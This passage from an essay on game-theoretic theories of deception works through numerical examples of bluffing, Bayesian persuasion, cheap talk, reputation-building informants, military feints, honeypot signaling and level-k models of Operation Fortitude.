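Ettinger and Jehiel are right about the single bluff, but a policy of bluffing is profitable. If Ann never bluffed and Bob knew it, he would fold whenever she bet. Her best hands would then win only the pot, and she would average 1/2 a coin per deal. Because she bluffs with half of her bad hands, Bob has to call half of her bets. Her best hands then earn 1.5 coins on average, and her average per deal rises to 3/4 of a coin. The extra quarter of a coin comes entirely from strong hands that Bob calls in case they are bluffs. Ann therefore profits from being known as a bluffer, whereas a deceiver is usually thought to profit when her victim believes her.

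Sobel can reply that his definition doesn't require a profit. He can also appeal to common usage, which he wants his terms to broadly follow, since most people would say that a player who bets a worthless hand is trying to deceive her opponent, even an expert one. The philosophers Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, likewise hold that deception should be possible in poker even if the receiver knows that the sender is engaged in it. But Sobel's definition also covers a doctor who withholds the details of a terminal diagnosis to spare the patient, which some people would call tact rather than deception.

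Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani take the opposite view. They describe deception as inducing false beliefs through communication and exploiting them, and they consider such beliefs "clearly incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis". As Sobel points out, they call a belief false when it is inconsistent with the prior and the equilibrium strategies, so Bob's estimate of 2/3 is not false in their sense even when Ann is bluffing. The two sides agree about everything that happens in the game, but disagree about whether "deceived" should describe Bob's position on one deal or his understanding of how Ann plays.

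A regulator may need a third definition. In 1983, the United States Federal Trade Commission adopted guidelines that call a practice deceptive only if it misleads, would mislead a consumer acting reasonably, and materially affects that consumer. Sobel's definition of deception doesn't require a material effect, but he argues that his notion of damage captures all three conditions.

### A judge who knows the prosecutor's method

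Ann decides whether to bet after seeing her cards, but the Sender in Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) commits in advance to how the evidence will be produced. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and minds both kinds of mistake equally. Both start out believing there is a 30 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, and the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge knows exactly which investigation the prosecutor chose.

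If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge always acquits, since the defendant is more likely to be innocent. If he chooses an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 per cent of the time. He can do better with an investigation that has two possible results, *g* for "guilty" and *i* for "innocent". A guilty defendant always produces *g*, while an innocent one produces *g* with probability 3/7 and *i* with probability 4/7.

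Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones produce *g*, and so do 70 × 3/7 = 30 of the innocent ones. The judge knows that half of the 60 defendants with this result are guilty, so she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers, so she convicts all 60. The prosecutor cannot get more convictions, because if a 31st innocent defendant also produced *g*, defendants with that result would be more likely to be innocent than guilty, and the judge would acquit all 61.

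The judge gives guilt a probability of 1/2 in 60 cases and 0 in the other 40, so her beliefs average to the prior, as Bayes' rule requires. The investigation produces twice as many convictions as full disclosure would, but she decides 70 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at the evidence.

All this depends on the fact that the prosecutor cannot hide or alter the result. If his report were cheap talk, he would always send whichever message brought more convictions, so the judge would learn nothing and acquit everyone. Kamenica (2019), in a review of later work, notes that Bayesian persuasion gives the Sender more power to commit than other models of communication do. He adds that a Sender could reach the same outcomes without committing to a reporting rule if he publicly chose how much to find out and then decided which verifiable findings to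 reveal.

Some researchers count this as deception. In *Deception-As-Defense Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sayin and Başar (2019) want to steer attackers by controlling the information that reaches them. They place Kamenica and Gentzkow's work among models of deception with "policy commitment". They call an informed party deceptive if he strategically removes, changes or adds content in his private information to control what someone else perceives. The prosecutor plausibly fits this definition, but so does almost any advocate who selects evidence for its effect.

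Whether the prosecutor deceives the judge is less clear under Sobel's definition. When an innocent defendant produces *g*, the judge gives innocence a probability of 1/2, whereas *i* would have made her certain of it. She is misled on that occasion, and in every 100 defendants, 30 innocent people are convicted this way. But the prosecutor could not have sent *i*, because the investigation produced *g* and he had to report it. He made his only choice before the investigation, when he knew no more about the defendant than the judge did. He
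exploited her willingness to convict at even odds, which she could correct by demanding a higher standard of proof, rather than any mistake in her reasoning. "Persuasion" therefore seems a better word for this than "deception".

### Advice that is vague on purpose

Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model of cheap talk covers partly shared interests, a case between the two drivers on the narrow road and the two armies. A stock analyst knows how good a share is and advises an investor, who decides how much to buy. Both want him to buy more of a better share, but the analyst wants him to buy somewhat more than he would choose. She cannot be fully honest in equilibrium, because if the investor took her reports at face value, she would inflate them. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium she divides the scale of quality into intervals and tells him only which interval the share is in, which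 Crawford calls intentional vagueness. As their interests move apart, she can convey less information, and eventually the only equilibrium is babbling.

Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The investor wants his purchase to equal the quality, the analyst wants him to buy 0.1 more than that, and each one's loss is the square of the distance between the purchase and the amount they want. One equilibrium has two intervals, which meet at 0.3. The analyst says "weak" in the lower interval and "strong" in the upper one, and the investor buys the midpoint of the interval she reports, which is 0.15 or 0.65. When quality is exactly 0.3, she wants him to buy 0.4, which is halfway between the two purchases, so she is indifferent between the two words. She prefers "weak" when quality is below 0.3 and "strong" when it is above.

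Suppose the quality is 0.32. The analyst says "strong" and the investor buys 0.65. If she had said "weak", he would have bought 0.15, which is closer to what he wants. The same thing happens at every quality between 0.3 and 0.4, so her message damages him in a tenth of all cases. But his average squared error is about 0.03, compared with about 0.08 if he ignored her and always bought 0.5. Sobel observes that a Receiver in this position is fully aware of what will happen to him, but can avoid it only by going back to babbling, which he likes less.

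The message at 0.32 is damaging but does not strictly meet Sobel's definition of deception. "Weak" would have ruled out the true quality, so it does not count as a more accurate message, and it would have helped only because 0.15 is near 0.32. Sobel acknowledges that his definition treats all false states alike. He suggests that where states have a natural order, one could define deception by how far a belief is from the truth.

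The wording of messages is arbitrary in this model. The sender could replace "strong" with "between 0.3 and 1", which is true, or with a falsehood that the investor knows how to interpret, and the purchases would be the same. Any equilibrium in which messages affect the purchase can therefore use either honest messages or lies. Crawford counts this type of result against the equilibrium approach, since it does not explain why real senders tend to lie in the direction that would benefit them if the listener believed them.

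### Misled compared with what?

Sobel compares the Receiver's belief with the belief another message would have produced. A rival approach compares it with his prior belief, so a message misleads only if it leaves him further from the truth than he was before. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a version in 2010. He counts a signal as misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises that of a false one, and as deception if the Sender sends it systematically and benefits at the Receiver's expense.

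Fallis and Lewis accept that a deceptive signal must mislead the receiver and benefit the sender, but they reject Skyrms's test for misleading. Suppose a street performer has hidden a ball under one of three cups and lets you turn over the third, which is empty. The probability that the ball is under each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those two is also empty, so the probability of a false possibility has risen, and Skyrms would have to say that you have been misled, even though you have learned something. Fallis and Lewis would count a signal as misleading only if it makes the probabilities as a whole less accurate. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* starts from a similar idea and scores accuracy by the logarithm of the probability that the receiver gives to the true state.

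Even after this repair, the two approaches disagree about half-disclosure. Suppose the performer knows that the ball is under the first cup and himself chooses to lift the empty third one. Your probability for the truth still rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so he has not misled you by the prior benchmark, but he has by Sobel's, because he could have lifted the first cup. Fallis and Lewis would say that he has kept you in the dark, which they regard as different from misleading you.

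Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating signal of their prey. Fallis and Lewis accept the awkward conclusion that this signal deceived males when the mimicry was new but no longer does now that the males' responses have adjusted, even though the females still catch and eat males.

Sobel has two objections to using the prior. First, a Receiver might be convinced of something false whatever he hears, and the Sender's message would then count as deceptive even though it had no influence on him. Second, every available message might drive the Receiver away from the truth, so the Sender could not avoid deceiving him. Both objections concern Receivers who reason badly, and neither situation arises in equilibrium. Sobel's comparison is more useful for deciding whether a Sender is to blame, because it depends on what she could have done instead. The prior is more useful for judging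 whether listening improved the Receiver's belief. Ann's bluff is deceptive by both standards, because it lowers Bob's probability for the truth from 1/2 to 1/3, and not betting would have raised it to 1.

Neither benchmark accounts for Operation Fortitude, because the Receiver ignores the announcement in the equilibrium of the attack game. Sobel applies his definitions to this game and concludes that the Sender lies, since the announcement doesn't describe the Sender's plan, but doesn't deceive or bluff. Ann's bet can influence Bob because she has more reason to bet with a strong hand than with a weak one. But in Crawford's simplified version of Fortitude, a dummy army in the Thames Estuary is equally easy to set up wherever the Allies mean to land.

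## Do hidden motives, reputation or noisy signals make room for deception?

The Receiver in the attack game ignores the announcement because it comes from an enemy and because a false one is as easy to send as a true one. Game theorists have built models that remove one of these reasons but still assume that every player is rational and knows the others' strategies. In some, the Receiver doesn't know whose side the Sender is on. In others, the Sender's real preparations leak out, or the Receiver has some chance of catching a false signal.

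### The enemy who behaves like a friend

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies people who must decide whether to trust somebody whose motives they don't know. Promises don't help, because a friend and an enemy can make the same ones. A Sender becomes credible only by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information, so people have a reason to behave reliably over a long relationship even without a binding contract. But an enemy can also provide accurate information for a while. Crawford says the enemy's incentive is to build a reputation as the Receiver's friend and eventually exploit it.

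Suppose an intelligence service will receive two reports from an informant. There is a 60 per cent chance that she is a friend, who wants the service to succeed, and a 40 per cent chance that she is an enemy, who gains whatever the service loses. The service can act on each report or ignore it. If it acts on the first report, it gains 1 if the report is true and loses 1 if it is false. If it acts on the second, it gains or loses 4. Ignoring a report yields 0. The service learns whether the first report was true before it receives the second.

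A friend tells the truth both times. An enemy always lies in the second report, because she no longer has a reputation to protect. If she also lies in the first, she gains 1, but the service finds her out and ignores her second report. If she tells the truth first, she loses 1 and then gains 4, for a total of 3, so she waits. If the second report were worth less than 2, she would lie in the first.

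After a true first report, the service still believes with probability 0.6 that the informant is a friend, since a friend and an enemy would both have sent it. (A false first report never occurs in this equilibrium, but if one did, the service could reasonably conclude that she was an enemy.) Acting on the second report earns 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8 on average, so the service acts on it and learns only afterwards whether she was a friend or an enemy. It averages 1.8 over both reports, compared with 1 if it trusted only the first and 0 if it trusted neither. However, four times in ten she betrays the service, leaving it with a net loss of 3.

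With a lower prior, the informant has to build her reputation instead of just keeping it. Suppose the chance that she is a friend is only 40 per cent. If an enemy always told the truth first, the service's belief would stay at 0.4 and it would ignore the second report, so her honesty would be wasted. If she always lied first, a true report would prove that the informant was a friend, and she would do better to send one. In equilibrium she tells the truth in the first report two times in three. The beliefs then develop as follows:

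| First report | Probability | Belief that the informant is a friend | What the service does with the second report |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | Acts on it half the time |
| False | 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 | 0 | Ignores it |

If the service believes with probability 0.5 that the informant is a friend, it is indifferent between acting on her second report and ignoring it. Acting on it half the time makes an enemy indifferent between telling the truth and lying in her first report, since the truth earns her −1 + 1/2 × 4 = 1, the same as a lie. The service still gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from acting on the first report, even though the informant is initially more likely to be an enemy than a friend. By Sobel's later definition, the enemy's true report is deceptive about her motives, because a lie would have revealed them.

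Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* and Milgrom and Roberts's *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, both from 1982, had already used uncertainty about a player's type to explain reputation. Their standard case is a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors. An ordinary store loses money in a price war, but competitors think there is a small chance that this store would fight one anyway. An ordinary store may then fight the first few newcomers so that later ones stay away. Like Sobel's enemy, it accepts a loss now so that others will mistake it for a different type.

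The enemy in the example can betray the service only once, because one lie exposes her. Bénabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992) studies market insiders whose own information is imperfect, so investors can't be sure whether a false statement was a lie or an honest mistake. Suppose 60 per cent of insiders are honest, and forecasts are wrong 20 per cent of the time when they come from honest insiders and 50 per cent when they come from dishonest ones. A wrong forecast then lowers the probability that an insider is honest from 0.6 to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.20) = 0.375, and a correct one raises it to about 0.71. A dishonest insider can therefore mislead investors, recover some credibility and mislead them again.

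These models suit the double agents of Operation Fortitude, since German intelligence believed the agents were working for Germany. The models don't explain the fake army's influence, because the Germans knew whose side General Patton was on.

### Feints that divert real force

An attacker can't prepare a large operation in complete secrecy, but she can use some of her resources to make the preparations misleading. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) gives a business example from the 1870s, when a group of oil producers planned a 110-mile pipeline to escape Standard Oil's control of transport in Pennsylvania. They ran fake surveys so that Standard would not know which route to block, and the pipeline surprised the company when it opened in 1879.

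In their model, an attacker and a defender each divide one unit of force between two places, *a* and *b*. The attacker may care about both places to different degrees, but in the simplest case she cares about only one, and her payoff is her force there minus the defender's. The defender doesn't know which place she cares about and initially considers both equally likely. Before he divides his force, he sees a signal that points to *a* or *b*. The more force she sends to a place, the more likely the signal is to point there, and if she sends all of it, the signal is certain to point there.

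Babbling is impossible in this game. If the defender ignored the signal, the attacker would have no reason to waste force on a feint and would send everything to her target. But the signal would then reveal the target, so the defender would want to use it.

A feint can succeed only because the signal is imprecise. Suppose the defender could see exactly how the attacker had divided her force, and that some division let an attacker who wants *a* outnumber him there. An attacker who wants *b* would avoid that division because it would leave her outnumbered at *b*, whereas sending everything to *b* would ensure that she at least matched him. The defender could therefore conclude that the target was *a* and send everything there, which would remove the attacker's advantage.

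Hendricks and McAfee compare each signal with one that points to each place with a probability equal to that place's share of the attacker's force. They call a signal noisy if it is worse than this benchmark at showing where the larger force is, and revealing if it is better.

With a noisy signal, the attacker always makes a small feint. Suppose that diverting 5 per cent of her force makes the signal point to the true target only 60 per cent of the time, and that a cautious defender divides his force in proportion to his beliefs, sending 0.6 of it to the place indicated. On average he has 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 at her target, so her advantage is 0.95 − 0.52 = 0.43. Without the feint, the signal would certainly point to her target, and her advantage would be only 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

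With a revealing signal, such a small feint does not fool the defender. A large feint would also fail if she used it every time, because the defender would assume her target was the place the signal did not point to, so she has to randomise. In the extreme case, the signal almost always points to the place with more force. Against the same cautious defender, she sends everything to her target three times in four, and otherwise sends slightly more than half to the other place. The defender should therefore give the signal a 3/4 chance of pointing to her target, and he sends 3/4 of his force where it points. An all-out attack gives her an advantage of 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. With the feint, she has almost 1/2 at her target and faces 1/4, so her advantage is almost 1/4.

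A clearer signal can therefore hurt the attacker or help her, depending on how clear it already is:

| Signal | Attacker's best approach | Her average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Almost uninformative | Tiny feint every time | 1/2 |
| Points to each place in proportion to its force | Several divisions do equally well | 0 |
| Almost always points to the larger force | Occasional large feint | 1/4 |

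In the lower half of the table, greater clarity helps her because she needs to divert less force to produce a false signal. Hendricks and McAfee prove this in general, but their proof that clarity hurts her in the upper half assumes a risk-neutral defender.

They consider the Normandy invasion an example of the noisy case, but it fits awkwardly. In their model of that case, the defender divides his force almost equally, adding only a little where the signal points, and the signal is right more often than not. The Germans kept nineteen divisions at the Pas-de-Calais after the landing because signals pointed to the wrong place. In the model, signals can mislead the defender this way only by chance.

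In 2001, Crawford raised three objections to an earlier version of Hendricks and McAfee's model, in which the attacker also chose her target. One was that faking an army took so few resources that it was closer to cheap talk than to a diversion of force. The bombing that Hendricks and McAfee describe partly answers this objection, since the Allies dropped two bombs on Calais for every bomb on Normandy, even after the invasion had begun, but bombing is a different kind of signal from plywood aircraft and inflatable tanks.

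Crawford also objects that the model treats the two places alike, so it can't explain why the Allies didn't feint at Normandy and attack Calais. Hendricks and McAfee report trying unequal targets and finding no qualitative difference in behaviour. This doesn't answer his objection, because the attacker still chooses her target at random in that version. He thinks a theory of Fortitude shouldn't leave the choice to chance.

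He also doubts that both sides would know enough to find the equilibrium in a battle fought only once, because it can depend on a delicate balance of probabilities that varies with the details of the signal. The published model needs less randomising, because the attacker has a single best way to divide his forces when the signal is noisy. But the defender must still know how large a feint to expect and how strongly it affects what he sees.

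### A detector that sometimes catches the lie

Correct beliefs are more plausible in computer networks, because intruders attack many systems and can learn how defenders usually behave. Defenders often install honeypots, which are decoy computers that no legitimate user has a reason to visit. A real system normally looks busy and a honeypot looks idle, but the defender can run software that makes either one look like the other. An intruder may notice the disguise, for example because simulated mouse movements follow an unnatural pattern.

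Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, represent this by adding a detector to a cheap-talk game in which the defender is the Sender and the intruder is the Receiver. If the alarms were random, the game would be ordinary cheap talk, and if the detector were perfect, the Sender could not lie successfully. In their example, the detector sounds for 90 per cent of disguised systems and, by mistake, for 30 per cent of undisguised ones. The intruder gains 15 by attacking a real system instead of withdrawing, and 22 by withdrawing from a honeypot instead of attacking it. The defender wants the intruder to make the opposite choice in each case.

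Suppose that 10 in every 100 systems are honeypots, and that the defender makes them all look busy. The detector sounds an alarm for 9 of the 10 honeypots and for 27 of the 90 real systems. If the intruder attacks all 36, he gains 27 × 15 = 405 and loses 9 × 22 = 198, so he should attack despite the alarm. He should also attack the systems that don't set it off, so the detector is no use to him when honeypots are this rare.

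The alarm starts to matter when the share of honeypots, *p*, is large enough for the two sides of this calculation to balance, so that 0.3 × 15 × (1 − *p*) = 0.9 × 22 × *p*. This gives a *p* of about 0.19. The same kind of calculation gives the other limits:

| Share of honeypots | How the defender makes systems look | What the intruder does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9% | All busy or all idle | Attacks everything |
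| 9–19% | All busy | Attacks everything |
| 19–67% | A mixture | Uses both appearance and alarm |
| 67–83% | All idle | Withdraws from everything |
| Above 83% | All busy or all idle | Withdraws from everything |

In the middle range, both sides randomise. Pawlick and colleagues work out the case where 28 per cent of systems are honeypots. The defender disguises about 53 per cent of her honeypots as busy and about 9 per cent of her real systems as idle. Without an alarm, the intruder attacks systems that look busy and withdraws from those that look idle. With an alarm, he does the opposite five times in six.

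Out of 1,000 systems, about 149 honeypots and 656 real systems look busy. The alarm sounds for about 134 of these honeypots and 197 of the real systems. The intruder would gain about 2,950 from attacking the 197 real systems and lose about the same from attacking the 134 honeypots, so he is willing to randomise after an alarm.

The defender is indifferent as well. If she leaves a honeypot looking idle, the alarm sounds 30 per cent of the time, and the intruder attacks five out of six times when it does, so the probability of an attack is 0.3 × 5/6 = 0.25. If she disguises it, he attacks whenever the alarm fails and one time in six when it sounds, so the probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.25. A real system escapes attack a quarter of the time, whether she disguises it or not. The intruder therefore chooses correctly for three systems in four.

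A better detector sometimes helps the deceiver. When there are few honeypots (decoy systems) and the intruder's detector is poor, he attacks every system. A better detector gives him a reason to pay attention to alarms, and false alarms then lead him to leave some real systems alone. Pawlick and colleagues conclude that defenders shouldn't always try to remove every clue that a system is a decoy.

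The detector also affects how often the defender tells the truth, but more lying does not necessarily mean more successful deception. A more cautious detector than the one above might catch 70 per cent of disguises and give false alarms 10 per cent of the time. If the intruder's two gains are equal, then in the middle range the defender's signals are true three-quarters of the time with the first detector and only a quarter of the time with the second. The intruder still makes the right choice equally often with either, because he knows how honest to expect her to be.

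### Sensors that the opponent can manipulate

An intruder facing very few honeypots ignores his detector because it can't change his decision. A Receiver may also have to ignore information because his opponent has too much control over it. *Deception in Non-Cooperative Games with Partial Information* (Hespanha, Ateşkan and Kızılocak, 2000) studies a defender who divides three units between two targets and an attacker who strikes one of them. The defender is now the Sender, since she can leave a unit uncamouflaged for the attacker's sensors to find. The attacker loses 0 if he meets no units, 1 if he meets all three, and intermediate amounts *c*₁ and *c*₂ if he meets one or two. The defender gains whatever he loses.

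A defender can deceive an attacker by putting two camouflaged units at one target and a single visible unit at the other, so that the weaker target looks better defended. If she controlled everything the sensors detected, the attacker could ignore the sensors and choose a target at random, and she would gain nothing from showing him a unit. The problem is harder when the sensors sometimes also detect camouflaged units.

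Suppose the attacker's sensors find a visible unit with probability 0.9 and each camouflaged unit with probability 0.5. At the stronger target, which has two camouflaged units, they detect at least one with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The defender leaves the single unit at the weaker target visible 62.5 per cent of the time and camouflages it otherwise, so the sensors detect it with probability 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.75. The attacker therefore cannot learn from the readings which target is weaker, even though the sensors find half of the camouflaged units.

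If a divided defence is reasonably effective, meaning that *c*₁ + *c*₂ is at least 1, the attacker can do no better than toss a coin, just as if he had no sensors. With *c*₁ = 0.4 and *c*₂ = 0.8, for example, he loses 0.6 on average with or without them. For the sensors to be useful, they would need to be no less likely to detect at least one of two camouflaged units than to detect a single visible unit. If they find visible units 90 per cent of the time, they must find each camouflaged unit about 68 per cent of the time. Hespanha's later chapter *Application and Value of Deception* calls such sensors trustworthy. An attacker with trustworthy sensors should strike the target that appears undefended, even though the defender may still be trying to mislead him.

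Deception also has a drawback for the defender, because she has to divide her units to use it. If *c*₁ + *c*₂ is less than 1, a divided defence is so weak that she often prefers to put all three units at one target. That leaves no unit at the other target as a decoy, so the attacker benefits from using his sensors some of the time, even if they aren't trustworthy.

Hespanha takes the game as proof that deception can arise between strictly rational players. He is right that the defender sometimes displays a unit to make the weaker target look stronger. But when the sensors are untrustworthy and a divided defence is effective, the visible unit leaves the attacker uninformed rather than fooled, just as jamming his sensors would.

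### Would the victims act differently if they knew?

The victims in these models know the other player's strategy. The intelligence service knows that an enemy informant would tell the truth in her first report and lie in her second, but it acts on the second report anyway because the informant is probably a friend. The intruder knows how many honeypots the defender disguises, and the attacker with untrustworthy sensors knows why he should ignore them. They may all regret their choices afterwards, but none of them would use a different strategy next time.

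Some of the literature describes this kind of ignorance as deception. In *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception*, Zhang and Zhu (2018) study a Sender who faces a larger penalty the further her report departs from the truth. They call the Receiver "deceivable" over a range of possible states if he knows only that the true state lies within it. He then chooses the action that minimises his average loss over that range, so he is uncertain but not systematically mistaken.

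Hidden motives can explain why an enemy waits for the right moment to betray someone and why her victim had good reason to trust her. Noisy signals can explain why an army defends the wrong place. But if the Germans consistently gave too much weight to signals like the fake army, they were systematically deceived, and no model in which they know the Allies' strategy can explain that.

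## What changes when some players are naive or think only a few steps ahead?

If a Receiver who knows the Sender's strategy cannot be systematically deceived, a theory of systematic deception must include the possibility that he is wrong about that strategy. The smallest change is to keep both players rational and drop only the assumption that their beliefs are correct. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently published this idea in 1984. They called a strategy rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what the other player will do, where that belief includes only strategies that are best responses to some belief of her own, and so on without end. If it is common knowledge that both players are rational, both choose rationalizable strategies, but either may predict the other wrongly.

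In the attack game, a German commander may defend Calais because he expects the Allies to land there. He may expect this because he thinks they expect to find him at Normandy. They might expect that if they thought he was preparing for a landing at Normandy, and he might prepare for one if he thought they expected to find him at Calais. The reasoning can repeat from there, and nobody in it is irrational. But the commander is wrong about what the Allies expect. They expect to find him at Calais, so they land at Normandy and win.

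The same chain of reasoning supports the other three outcomes equally well. Adding the announcement doesn't narrow them down, because the Receiver can find a reason to believe it, invert it or ignore it, and each of the Sender's eight strategies is a best response to one of these habits. Rationalizability therefore allows a rational player to be fooled but excludes nothing in this game. It also doesn't explain why a fake army opposite Calais should make anyone expect an attack there.

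### Starting from the literal meaning

In level-k models, a player starts with a naive picture of the others, called the anchor, and reasons a small number of steps from it. At level 1 she best-responds to the anchor, at level 2 she best-responds to a level-1 player, and so on. Crawford stresses that she understands the game and maximises her payoff, and departs from equilibrium only in how she forms her beliefs. He compares level-k reasoning with Keynes's account of newspaper contests in which readers win by choosing the faces that most other readers choose. Keynes thought that players try to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be, and that a few go further.

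In games without messages, the usual anchor is a player who chooses at random. Crawford uses a different one for games with messages. He argues that when people hear a message, even from an enemy, they first work out what it literally means and only then consider why the enemy sent it. His anchors are therefore a Sender who tells the truth and a Receiver who believes her. In the attack game they lead to these rules:

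| Steps from the anchor | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Announces Calais and attacks Calais | Believes the message |
| 1 | Expects belief, so announces Normandy and attacks Calais | Expects a lie, so inverts the message |
| 2 | Expects inversion, so announces Calais and attacks Calais | Expects the truth, so believes the message |
| 3 | Expects belief, so announces Normandy and attacks Calais | Expects a lie, so inverts the message |

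The pattern repeats, so Crawford can sort all the limited Senders into truth-tellers and liars, and all the limited Receivers into believers and inverters. A truth-teller may still be trying to deceive, since at level 2 she tells the truth as a double bluff.

All of these Senders attack Calais, the more valuable target. Those who reason at all choose it because they expect to fool the Receiver completely, and Crawford assumes that the truthful anchor type attacks there too. Limited players can therefore deceive each other, but a model with only such players can't explain a landing at Normandy.

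### Adding sophisticated players

Crawford's solution, published in final form in 2003, was to mix the limited players with sophisticated ones, who are fully rational and know how common each kind of player is. Players can't see which kind of opponent they face. The limited players follow fixed rules, and the sophisticated players choose equilibrium strategies given those rules and how common each one is.

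Suppose that 40 per cent of Senders are truth-tellers, 40 per cent are liars and 20 per cent are sophisticated. Among Receivers, 50 per cent are believers, 20 per cent are inverters and 30 per cent are sophisticated. Success at Calais is again worth 1.5 and success at Normandy 1. In equilibrium, the sophisticated Sender announces Calais and attacks Normandy, as the Allies did, and the sophisticated Receiver defends Calais whatever he hears. The table gives the Sender's winnings in each possible meeting:

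| | Believer (0.5) | Inverter (0.2) | Sophisticated (0.3) | Sender's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Truth-teller (0.4)** | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| **Liar (0.4)** | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| **Sophisticated (0.2)** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| **Receiver's average loss** | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | |

The sophisticated Sender announces Calais and attacks Normandy. She beats the believers and the sophisticated Receivers, who both defend Calais. They make up 80 per cent of Receivers, so she earns an average of 0.8. If she announced Normandy and attacked Calais, she would win the larger prize but only from the believers, for an average of 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. She would earn 0.5 by truthfully announcing Normandy and 0.3 by truthfully announcing Calais. In the standard equilibrium, where everyone is sophisticated, she would earn 0.6.

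The sophisticated Receiver does best to defend Calais whichever announcement he hears. "Calais" comes from a truth-teller with probability 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, and otherwise from a sophisticated Sender. If he defends Normandy after hearing it, the truth-tellers beat him at Calais, and he loses 2/3 × 1.5 = 1 on average. If he defends Calais, the sophisticated Senders beat him at Normandy, and he loses only 1/3 on average. "Normandy" comes only from liars, who attack Calais, so he defends Calais and loses nothing. Six announcements in ten are "Calais", so his overall average loss is 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2.

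The sophisticated Receiver can decide to defend Calais without predicting what the sophisticated Sender will do. Even if all the sophisticated Senders sent the same message and attacked Normandy, the limited Senders using that message would outnumber them two to one, so defending Calais would still be best. Once the sophisticated Sender sees this, she can work out her own best strategy. Crawford shows that in every pure-strategy equilibrium of his model, the sophisticated players can find their strategies by eliminating bad options in at most three steps. They need to know the payoffs and how common each type is, which Crawford thinks people could learn from conflicts that are only roughly similar. This is more plausible than the Germans having worked out exactly how often the Allies would randomise.

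With limited players present, the game between the sophisticated players is no longer zero-sum. The Sender averages 0.8 while the Receiver loses only 0.2, because she also wins from believers and he meets a sophisticated Sender only one time in five. Her announcement is not cheap talk either, because changing it would move the believers' and inverters' armies however the sophisticated Receiver interpreted it. The announcement also gives him evidence about what kind of Sender she is.

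Whether the equilibrium takes this form depends on three conditions:

- Believers must outnumber inverters, as they do here by 0.5 to 0.2. Otherwise the Sender would do better to mislead the inverters.
- 1.5 times the share of believers, plus the share of inverters, must be less than 1. Here it is 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.95. This makes a win at Normandy against everyone but the inverters worth more than a win at Calais against the believers alone.
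- The share of sophisticated Senders must be less than 1.5 times the share of truth-tellers. Here 0.2 is well below 0.6. With too few truth-tellers to hide among, the sophisticated Sender could no longer induce a sophisticated Receiver to defend Calais.

A fourth comparison, between the share of believers and 1/(1 + *a*) = 0.4, determines only what the sophisticated Sender would do if she had announced Normandy by mistake. Believers make up more than 0.4 of Receivers, so she would then attack Calais.

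### Why she wins at Normandy

The sophisticated Receiver knows that some Senders will fool him at Normandy, but he accepts this because he would otherwise lose more, and more often, at Calais. In equilibria where players don't randomise, a sophisticated Sender can't fool him at Calais. She would have to send a message that led him to defend Normandy, then attack Calais. But the limited Senders all attack Calais too, so everyone who sent that message would be attacking Calais, and he would defend it.

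This is Crawford's answer to the puzzle of why the Allies took the less valuable win. But a feint at Normandy can still make sense if it is aimed at believers. Suppose 60 per cent of Receivers were believers, 20 per cent were inverters and 20 per cent were sophisticated. A sophisticated Sender who announced Normandy and attacked Calais would earn 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, compared with 0.8 from the Fortitude strategy. She would choose this "reverse Fortitude", but a sophisticated Receiver would defend Calais and lose nothing. In his 2019 lecture, Crawford makes the broader claim that sophisticated Senders never try for the larger prize in a sensible equilibrium. His earlier analysis supports only the narrower claim that they can't fool sophisticated Receivers that way.

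The model is less successful at explaining the other puzzle, why the Germans let an enemy's message influence them. The sophisticated Receiver defends Calais with or without a fake army in the Thames Estuary, because most of the Senders he might face would attack there. Only believers and inverters change their behaviour in response to the message. Believers are systematically deceived, since they defend Normandy whenever they hear "Normandy", and every Sender who says it attacks Calais. The sophisticated Receiver is at most misled occasionally. Crawford describes the rational players in such equilibria as exploiting the others without being fooled themselves. If the dummy tanks did persuade the German staff to move divisions, the staff have to be modelled as believers.

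The model also covers the double bluff on the Huarong Road. If we swap the shares of believers and inverters in the example, the sophisticated Sender earns 0.8 by truthfully announcing Normandy and attacking there. Inverters think the announcement is a trick and defend Calais, and sophisticated Receivers defend Calais anyway. Like Kongming with his campfires, she wins by telling the truth, but in the less valuable place.

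### When most players are sophisticated

With enough sophisticated players, the game returns to the standard result. Suppose 80 per cent of Senders are now sophisticated, 10 per cent are truth-tellers and 10 per cent are liars. Among Receivers, 70 per cent are sophisticated, 20 per cent are believers and 10 per cent are inverters.

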